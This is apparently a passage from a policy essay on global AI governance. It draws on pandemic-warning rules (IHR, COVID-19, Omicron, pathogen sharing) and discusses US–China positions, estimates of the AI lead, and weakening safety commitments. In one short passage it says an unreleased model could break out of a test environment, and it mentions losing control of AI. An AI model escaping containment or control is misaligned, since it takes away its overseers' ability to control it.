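The best-known change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or probably will, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Equity and solidarity are now principles of the Regulations, and WHO must work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines and medicines. Two changes from "may" to "should" matter more for early warning. A government that lacks the information to complete the flow chart should now keep WHO advised. If a government turns down WHO's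 offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should now share what it knows with other countries.

The amendments kept the 24-hour limit and added no penalties. They also still did not cover "deep prevention", meaning work to stop outbreaks from starting, whereas a warning system operates only after something has gone wrong. *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) lists the same gap among the shortcomings of the 2005 text.

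Amendments apply to every member that does not reject them in time. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports. The administration argued that the changes would give WHO too much influence over domestic health policy. Israel and Italy also rejected them. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had turned down an earlier amendment, had until 19 March 2026 to decide. The older text, including the 24-hour rule, still applies to parties that reject the new one. The United States also left WHO in January 2026.

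Much of the Regulations' reach comes from this opt-out procedure, because nearly two hundred parliaments did not have to vote for them. The procedure depends on WHO's constitution, which lets the Assembly make such regulations, and no organisation has that power over AI.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The Regulations met their hardest test in Wuhan, in central China, twelve years after they came into force.

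| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2019 | A researcher in Beijing submits a nearly complete sequence of the virus to GenBank, a US public database, which does not publish it because it receives no answer to technical questions |
| 30 December | Wuhan health officials send hospitals an urgent notice, which leaks online |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces 27 cases of pneumonia on a website, where WHO staff find the statement |
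| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China replies with 44 cases; the national health commission forbids laboratories to publish results without permission |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai completes the genome |
| 11 January | Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, posts Zhang's sequence online |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people |
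| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

WHO learned of the outbreak from a website and news reports, so its right to use unofficial sources worked as intended. China took two days to reply instead of one. The world still heard about COVID-19 sooner than it had about SARS, roughly a month after the first known patients fell ill compared with about three months. The internet probably helped as much as the Regulations did, because the leaked notice was circulating before Wuhan made any public statement.

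The delay in publishing the genome did more damage than the late reply. Several Chinese laboratories had the full sequence days before anyone published it, and scientists abroad could not design tests or vaccines without it. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release. The American company Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January, two days after the sequence appeared, and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March.

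The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up to review the handling of COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that the emergency committee could have recommended declaring an international emergency by 22 January 2020. It was equally critical of governments, most of which waited after the warning to see how the disease would develop, and it called February a lost month. Better notification would have saved some days in January, but governments wasted more time than that after they were warned.

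### Omicron and the travel bans

South Africa followed the Regulations. Its scientists noticed an unusual coronavirus variant in samples from mid-November 2021, and the government reported it to WHO on 24 November. The health minister and the scientists announced it the next day. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November.

Britain had by then suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the European Union, the United States and dozens of other countries imposed restrictions within days. WHO had advised against blanket bans. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of that sequencing, warned that cancelled flights were also holding up the chemicals his laboratories needed to continue.

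The travel bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch laboratories retested old samples and found it in two from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported anything. Britain took the southern African countries off its red list on 15 December, when the variant was already spreading fast in London. The bans may have given governments a few days to prepare, but they put most of the burden on the countries that had found the variant, even though nobody knew where it had started.

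The Regulations allow a country to go beyond WHO's advice if it has a scientific reason, which it must send to WHO within 48 hours when the measure significantly interferes with travel. They set no penalty for giving a bad reason. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, reviewers found that about a quarter of countries had imposed travel or other restrictions that WHO had not recommended. The Regulations require countries to report outbreaks and expect other countries to respond with restraint, but frightened governments often ignore that expectation.

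### Has reporting become faster?

Emily Chan and colleagues examined 281 outbreaks that WHO verified between 1996 and 2009. In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they estimated that the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14, and the time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. The improvement was large but gradual, and it began a decade before the Regulations took effect. Online news and cheaper laboratory tests arrived over the same years, and the data do not separate their effects from the law's.

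Benido Impouma and colleagues studied 296 outbreaks in WHO's African region in a later period, 2017 to 2019. Over those years, outbreaks were detected and ended sooner, but notifying WHO took longer. The study does not establish why, though its findings are consistent with the idea that money and training improve detection, while the decision to tell others depends on politics.

A newer standard gives health services seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible national authorities and seven more days to begin a proper response. When Aaron Bochner and colleagues applied it in 2023 to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, about a quarter met all three targets. WHO set a stricter goal in October 2026, when it launched a five-year plan for detecting new threats within 24 hours, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration,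 but Not By Consensus* (2026).

These studies can include only outbreaks that somebody eventually reported. They support the claim that warnings now arrive sooner than they did in the 1990s, but they don't show how much of the change a legal duty produced.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

Other countries want a warning from the place where an outbreak begins, but they also want the virus or its genetic sequence so that they can make tests and vaccines. The Regulations require governments to send information such as laboratory results, but not samples.

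For decades, laboratories sent influenza viruses to WHO's network without conditions. Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 bird flu viruses around the start of 2007, when it had more human deaths from the disease than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians would have had to buy any such vaccine at the market price, after richer countries had placed their orders. Supari argued that Indonesia owned the viruses found on its territory, a claim that became known as viral sovereignty. Critics replied that withholding the viruses endangered everyone, including Indonesians.

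The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of talks. Countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic with WHO's laboratory network, and companies that want the viruses sign a contract. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least a tenth of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, reserving another tenth at an affordable price, or licensing its methods to makers in poorer countries. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year, half its running costs. WHO spends most of this money on laboratories and preparation in countries that need help.

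The framework shows that rich and poor countries and drug companies can agree on an exchange and write it into contracts that survive changes of government. Its main promise is untested, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009. It does not cover seasonal flu. It also covers physical viruses more clearly than genetic sequences, so a company that can build a vaccine from a sequence it found online may never need to sign a contract.

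### GISAID

GISAID, the database that holds most of those sequences, came out of the same dispute. In 2006 a group of scientists proposed a compromise between withholding data and releasing it without conditions, and the database opened in 2008, at first for influenza. Anyone can use it for free, but users must register under their own names, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them and not repost the data elsewhere. GenBank and its partner databases let people download sequences anonymously and use them as they like.

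Better-funded groups had often been first to publish from samples collected by laboratories in poorer countries, and those laboratories were more willing to share on GISAID's terms. Chinese scientists put early coronavirus genomes there in January 2020, and by 2025 the database held about 17 million sequences of the virus. This is probably the largest voluntary exchange of data about a shared danger that rival states have ever maintained.

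Its rules also make the data harder to combine and republish. In January 2021 hundreds of scientists signed a letter urging colleagues to put coronavirus data in fully open databases, which allow both. GISAID's management has faced more serious complaints. In March 2023 it briefly suspended the accounts of an international team that had analysed Chinese samples from the Wuhan market where many early patients had worked. The Chinese researchers had not yet published their own analysis, and the team denied breaking the rules. The following month the journal *Science* reported that users had lost access after disagreements, and that it was hard to establish who governed the organisation. GISAID, a private body with 17 million sequences, had become essential to public health without the oversight that a public institution would have.

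### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

Governments tried to extend the influenza bargain to all dangerous pathogens in the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of talks. Under its Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system (PABS), those who supply data or samples would receive part of what others make from them. Participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO as they produced them, and donate at least half of that. Negotiators could not agree on how the system would work, so they left the details to an annex.

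The 2025 talks already showed why the subject was difficult. According to GHTC (2025), a coalition that promotes research on new health products, the United States and the European Union had sought ambitious duties to watch for outbreaks, and African countries objected that these were unaffordable and unfair. Poorer states wanted money for surveillance and a share of the vaccines before they took on those duties.

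By July 2026 the dispute had narrowed to two designs. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares them, and *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes how access would work under the African plan.

| | Africa Group: Federated Model | European Union: Hybrid Model |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and raw data stay | With the country or region that supplied them | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
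| How companies get access | They accept a data agreement with the country or region and sign a contract with WHO | Through several routes with different conditions |
| When duties to share benefits begin | At the point of access | Later and more flexibly, depending on the user and the commercial use |
| Main aim | Control over supply and a guaranteed return | Speed and wide participation |
| Main worry about it | Researchers and firms may go around it | Benefits may never arrive |

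The designs are more alike than the speeches suggest. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, legally binding contracts, and an identifier for each sample that stays attached to any sequence made from it, so that others can trace its origin. More than eighty countries, mainly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Buder notes that the Group for Equity has 33 members, including China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. The division is only roughly between rich and poor, since China makes vaccines on a huge scale but sides with the countries demanding a guaranteed share.

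European governments fear that contracts covering the earliest stages of research would slow the work, burden small companies and push scientists to find the data elsewhere. Poorer countries remember that at the end of 2021, a year after the first coronavirus vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November 2026, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience", Cullinan reports. South Africa's delegate had argued in May that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex", as quoted in The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026).

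The talks missed their original deadline of May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. It also told the negotiators to develop binding contracts between WHO and the companies, which leaves less room for the voluntary promises that manufacturers would prefer. A ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026) gives the new target, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow in January, February and March. The negotiators are still discussing basic matters. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that their September 2026 draft had an open note about whether to leave out influenza viruses.

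Countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts its annex, under both Article 31 of the agreement and the Assembly's resolution (World Health Assembly, 2025). Sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired the Independent Panel, told AFP in May that this could take two or three more years.

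Making the main text wait for the part about vaccines protects poorer countries. If the main text could take effect alone, richer governments would have their promises on surveillance and little reason to finish the vaccine part. But a dispute over one part has delayed everything else, including rules on prevention that few governments oppose. The 24-hour rule has been in force since 2007 because it did not depend on an agreement on vaccines.

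### Should countries that report be safe from punishment?

Many people draw the lesson from Omicron that a warning system must not punish those who use it. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a government expects to lose L from other countries' restrictions if it reports an outbreak, and to receive help worth A. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that the news gets out anyway. It then suffers the same restrictions plus H, the extra damage from being caught hiding. Reporting costs L − A, and silence costs q(L + H) on average, so reporting is the cheaper choice when

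q > (L − A)/(L + H).

With L = 10, A = 2 and H = 2, a government does better to report only if it thinks the chance of exposure, q, is above 67 per cent. If other countries halve their restrictions, the threshold falls to 43 per cent. If they keep the restrictions and raise their help to 6, it falls to 33 per cent. Better outside detection also makes reporting more attractive, by raising q. This calculation leaves out the benefit to a country of controlling its own outbreak early, which also favours reporting.

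Countries that report outbreaks can lose a lot of money. When India reported plague in Surat in 1994, other countries cut flights and refused Indian food, and estimates of the cost run to about $2 billion. Individuals who raise warnings also need protection. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about the new illness, and he died of it five weeks later. Nearly every industry with a good record of incident reporting, especially aviation, gives some protection to people who report honest mistakes.

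South Africa's own record is the best evidence that punishment doesn't always stop countries from reporting. It reported the Beta variant in December 2020 and suffered travel bans for it. It still reported Omicron eleven months later, within days of recognising it, and reported two more variants in 2022. Independent scientists with their own links abroad would have made it hard to keep the variants secret, and they may not have wanted secrecy anyway. Punishment probably deters reporting most where officials can keep a secret, and those governments are also the least likely to leave evidence of what they withheld.

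A promise not to punish is also hard to keep. A government that hears of a deadly new virus cannot wait for certainty, and voters will not approve of leaving the airports open. It may be more realistic to compensate the country that reported than to expect others not to impose bans. A fund that paid that country part of the cost of a ban would raise A without asking anyone to take a risk at the border. The Regulations include no such fund.

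### Must suppliers gain?

Indonesia's refusal and the deadlock over the annex support a second lesson, that countries will not keep supplying data if only others benefit. Pakistan's delegate said in November 2026, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." The influenza framework is the best evidence for this, because an agreement on what countries would get in return helped to settle Indonesia's refusal after appeals to solidarity had failed.

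GISAID is the best evidence that scientists will share data without a promise of vaccines. Laboratories in almost every country gave it millions of sequences in return for credit and the chance of a joint paper. This is partly because scientists made most of those decisions, and they value credit, while health ministers bargaining in Geneva have to think about doses. What suppliers need in return therefore depends on who they are, and it is sometimes quite small.

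Payment also has drawbacks. Each condition attached to data gives users a reason to look for another source, and a sequence, unlike a frozen sample, can spread everywhere after a single leak. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged this argument and answered that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. That is a good reply for a large company that needs legal certainty before it builds a factory, but a much weaker one for a laboratory racing to design a test.

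Throughout 2007, Indonesia kept reporting new human cases of H5N1 to WHO, which it treated as a duty, while withholding virus samples to bargain with. An agreement on AI could make the same division. Governments would report immediately and unconditionally that a serious incident had happened, and would negotiate separately over sharing the logs, attack methods or model details that others want to study. A pact that tied reporting to sharing this material might be delayed as long as the Pandemic Agreement has been.

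## The case against seeking a global agreement now

Pledges, clubs and warning pacts all need governments to negotiate, and the United States government does not want to negotiate global rules for AI. Its officials say such rules would make the country lose its lead and give power to unelected people. Some researchers who are far more worried about AI also doubt that a treaty is worth seeking now, either because they think American rules could work without China's agreement or because they expect rivals to agree only after a disaster.

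### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, gave the fullest official version of the case at the New Delhi summit, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. In his view, rules built around speculative risks protect established companies from competitors and keep poorer countries out of the AI economy. He also called safety an excuse for centralisation that makes "tyrannical control" more likely. He cited nuclear power as a cautionary example, saying its promise went unrealised for decades.

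A global body able to stop a dangerous model could also decide which countries get a safe one, and voters could not remove its staff in an election. People who fear AI most should take this risk seriously.

On 23 September 2026, at a UN Security Council meeting on AI convened by France, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments for safeguards. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Kratsios replied that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that Americans' own representatives would regulate for them, and that other governments should do the same for their people. A year earlier, in the same chamber, he had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Arms Control Association's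 *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

President Trump puts more weight on the American lead in AI. At the end of his Washington summit with Xi Jinping on 26 September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put that lead at a year or more and said of the technology, "I'm not looking to open it up." On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

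His government does accept some narrower arrangements. The two presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, has backed guardrails with China on nuclear weapons systems while refusing to "put a throttle on our innovators", as Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry* reports. The Shenzhen summit adopted a declaration that covers AI governance, but City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes APEC's framework as voluntary and non-binding.

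### What China supports and what it refuses

China's government supports global governance of AI, preferably through the UN, but rejects a slowdown. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a July speech in which Xi called for "risk early warning, and emergency response" and said AI must always remain under human control. He repeated the point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) says the Chinese account of the September summit also included an offer of joint work against the misuse of AI.

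At the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, spent much of his speech on access to AI. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he attacked "digital hegemony" and exclusive technology groups, and said AI should not become a "rich people's game". He also urged countries to promote open-source models, a Chinese strength. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on the sharing platform Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A treaty that restricted publishing model weights would therefore hurt China more than most countries.

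China refused to slow down in September, after Amodei urged American labs to "pace the frontier" by developing their strongest models more slowly while safety work catches up. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering". The state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

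When Beijing endorses global governance, it mostly means an equal voice and open access to the technology, while the leaders who signed the September call mean mandatory testing and capability thresholds. An agreement that both sides accepted could easily leave out the main demands of each.

### Would a treaty cost the United States its lead?

If the United States and China both kept to a limit, the American lead would stay about the same. The United States would lose ground only if the limit bound it alone or if China cheated. The fear of unaccountable bodies also applies much more to a global regulator than to the standards body that Trager proposes, under which national parliaments would write the laws and other governments would review them. Small countries still have reason to worry, since the Financial Action Task Force has put heavy pressure on governments that had little say in its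 standards, but the United States would have a permanent seat on the proposed body.

Sovereignty also does little to protect a country from an accident abroad. When Kratsios made a similar argument in 2025, Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* pointed out that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic if someone in another country used AI to design the pathogen. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that uncontrolled AI is a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

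Whether Trump is right about the lead depends mainly on whether each country could detect the other's cheating. The evidence currently favours him. Singer says the science of verification is "nascent" and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its model weights and training. If someone showed that inspectors could confirm a country was keeping to a limit without seeing the weights, most of the American objection would no longer hold.

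### Slowing down without a treaty

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk concluded that the United States could probably slow its AI development alone and stay ahead of China. Many people assume instead that Chinese labs would carry on at the same speed and eventually take the lead. ChinaTalk's conclusion strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for China.

Chinese labs owe much of their speed to American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. They also adopt methods that American labs have already proven, and buy specialised training data months after American labs do, when it is far cheaper.

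The estimate that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 behind without drafting, comes from four steps:

1. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared models by their public release dates and found that Chinese ones trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.
2. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated how far behind they should be. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, that should give a lead of about 13 months.
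3. The institute then used evidence such as experiments by the Chinese lab DeepSeek to estimate how much distillation helps. It put the gain at about 6.5 months, half the expected lead.
4. Adding those 6.5 months to the gap that Epoch observed gives 13 or 14 months.

The two methods agree well, since 13 minus 6.5 months is close to the observed gap. But the ChinaTalk analysis suggests two adjustments that would make them disagree. It adds about two months to the American lead, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for a while, and it assumes that drafting helps more than distillation alone. Together, these adjustments would put Chinese labs more than 15 months behind without help, which is more than the difference in computing power explains.

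The same figures give a rough estimate of the lead the United States would lose under a limit on computing power. A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, each adds 13/4, or 3.25, months. An r-fold American advantage in computing power then gives a lead of 3.25 × log₂ r months before any drafting.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if distillation wins back half |
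|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

If American labs gave up half their computing power, their lead would eventually shrink by between one and a half and just over three months, but they would still be ahead. ChinaTalk likewise judges that such limits would take away a chunk of the lead but not all of it.

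The analysis also considers requiring labs to test new models for longer before release. If labs waited six extra months, Chinese labs would get to learn from each new model six months later, and the gap might stay the same or even grow. But this rule would not slow development. An unreleased model can still break out of a test environment, so a delay protects the public better than it protects against losing control of the model in the lab.

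### What would overturn the estimate

Other estimates of the gap differ, though some probably share the same data. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months and quotes Saif Khan, a Washington analyst, who thinks it could almost double without distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half months. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Trump's figure of at least a year supports the case for slowing down much better, since a country that far ahead can lose a few months and still lead.

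The third step, on distillation, is the weakest. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. That shows distillation works, but not how many months a leading lab gains from it. If the gain is two months, Chinese labs would be only about nine months behind without distillation.

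More chips for China would also change the result. If they cut the American advantage from 16 times to four, the lead without drafting would shrink to about 6.5 months. The United States licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, and DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The scaling is also based on years in which people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, a short lead might grow quickly, and labs that agreed not to automate their research could fall behind faster than the table's estimates.

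Cutting Chinese labs off might also make them more original. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese account of a meeting paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass it.

Recent changes are already testing the estimate. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. In November the American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. If the defences hold and ChinaTalk is right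 about drafting, the gap should widen towards 13 months over the next year or so. If they hold and the gap stays at six or seven months, Chinese labs never depended on drafting that much. The result may be hard to interpret because resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies and the chip rules changed at the same time.

Even if the estimate is right, slowing alone gains only months. Amodei himself wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" over China. Chinese developers also publish most of their best models, so a dangerous ability that American rules hold back may be free to download about half a year after American labs first reach it. Six months is useful for something like repairing hospital software before a strong hacking model becomes available, but it is too short for a problem that might take safety researchers five years.

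American politics may not allow even that much. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of China rests largely on weak evidence. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leicht adds that a voluntary slowdown needs a shared standard and outside evaluators, and that if one developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain as before. A federal law could bind all developers, but Trump opposes slowing and Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time.

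### Waiting for a crisis

In the Chatham House report, Wilkinson and colleagues call binding coordination on much of AI "close to impossible" for now, and think better summits and clearer principles will not change that. The United States sees no reason to accept outside limits on companies it can regulate itself, and smaller powers fear losing access to the technology. A crisis could change their positions. Leaders would have to decide quickly, governments would find a veto harder to defend, and inaction would start to look worse than cooperation.

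After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. The financial crisis of 2008 led to new international banking rules in a little over two years. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed in September 2008. By the following April the G20 had set up the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers across national financial systems. By the end of 2010 regulators had agreed on Basel III, which more than doubled the minimum core capital that banks must hold against losses. Experts had understood the risks for years before both events.

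Neither response started from nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency was almost thirty years old when Chernobyl exploded, and the banking regulators' committee in Basel dated from 1974. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to prepare the following before an AI crisis:

- draft treaties in separate parts, which states could adopt quickly, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks
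- AI safety institutes with legal powers to respond, and fixed conditions for using them
- technical means to shut a model down, limit the damage or distribute a fix
- direct lines between governments and between experts, like the "red phones" of the Cold War
- trusted ways for companies to give governments their data on capabilities and failures
- plans for explaining the crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party

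Most of this work would be useful even if no crisis came. Drafting a treaty and agreeing on red lines already involves negotiating, so the report is a better argument against expecting quick results than against starting talks.

The theory that disasters lead to rules relies on examples that people remember because rules followed. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises "have not reliably produced good governance" and treat COVID-19 as a cautionary tale. Almost seven years after that pandemic began, no country can yet ratify the Pandemic Agreement. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a small test of the theory for AI. It helped bring company heads to the Security Council, where Hugging Face's chief executive spoke, but the United States still refused global rules. Supporters can answer that the incident did too little damage, but they could say the same after every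 failure unless they state in advance how much damage would be enough.

A crisis could also push rivals further apart. Schaefer thinks a major security incident is the only thing that might make Beijing rethink how it handles open-weight releases. But Schaefer also thinks Beijing's conduct over COVID-19 suggests it would "shut the door" and not share what had happened. Washington might then assume the worst about the cause.

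The case for waiting therefore depends on the first serious AI disaster being bad enough to persuade both governments to act, clear enough in its cause that they do not blame each other, and mild enough that they can still act afterwards. Chernobyl and the failure of Lehman Brothers met all three conditions. An engineered pandemic, or a war that began with a machine's mistake, might leave the governments blaming each other and unable to act.

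## Have AI norms weakened under competition?

Pledges, clubs and warning pacts would all depend at first on promises that nobody can enforce. Several such promises about AI weakened between the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and early December 2026.

Governments and companies sometimes loosen rules for reasons other than competition, such as a change of leadership or a rule that proved unworkable or more expensive than expected. A weaker rule therefore does not by itself prove that competition wears norms down. Competition is the cause only if the rule would have survived without what rivals did or were expected to do. The best evidence is a new rule whose text refers to rivals, followed by what the people who changed the rule said at the time. Their explanations deserve some suspicion, because a company that drops an expensive promise looks better blaming competitors than admitting it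 did not want to pay, and a government that has given way to a trade rival may prefer to call the change a simplification.

### Summits and government rules

A February 2026 column in Mint traced a declining emphasis on safety through the names of the AI summits. Britain called the first one, in 2023, a summit on AI safety. The 2024 summit in Seoul dropped the word, and the themes of the next two were "Action" (Paris, 2025) and "Impact" (New Delhi, 2026). The columnist blamed the rivalry between the United States and China, in which each government can point to the other's progress as a reason not to slow down.

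The changing names of the AI summits are poor evidence that norms have weakened, because the host chooses the name. France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to have access to AI. None of the summit declarations required anyone to test a model, so there was no testing requirement to weaken.

American policy is better evidence. An order President Biden signed in October 2023 legally required developers of the largest models to send the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later signed a replacement whose stated aim was to sustain American dominance in AI. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit the next month that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The government had dropped a rule and given rivalry as a reason. But the 2024 Republican platform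 had already promised the repeal, partly because the party objected to what it called left-wing ideas in the order, so Trump would probably have revoked it even without a Chinese rival.

The European Union's delay also has more than one cause. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and some member states had not yet appointed regulators. Competition was a reason too. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year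 pause to protect Europe's competitiveness, and the European Commission presented the amendment as part of a drive to make the EU more competitive.

The delay is weak evidence about norms for frontier AI, because the EU postponed rules that would have applied to many thousands of ordinary European firms but kept the duties for the few, mostly foreign developers of the most powerful models. The same amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people.

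### The promises made at Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. All twenty promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such frameworks in early 2026, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none. The twelve included all the leading American developers. Most of the signatories without a framework build smaller models and are under less pressure to race, so neglect explains their failure better than competition does.

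Some leading companies published their safety documents late. Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul. Google said the first release had been experimental. Both companies were in a hurry, but neither blamed its rivals for the delay.

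The evidence about testing is more direct. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days to examine new models, down from months. People who knew the process attributed this to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. The shorter testing did not break any rule the company had published, because its framework did not specify how long testing should take.

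### Clauses about rivals

Companies have also added clauses about competitors to their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April 2025, covers cases where another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the change.

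The clause is narrower than critics often suggest. OpenAI may use it only if doing so does not meaningfully raise overall risk, the company publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI says it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That condition limits how far one step can go, but the least careful developer can still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a looser clause, under which the company's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

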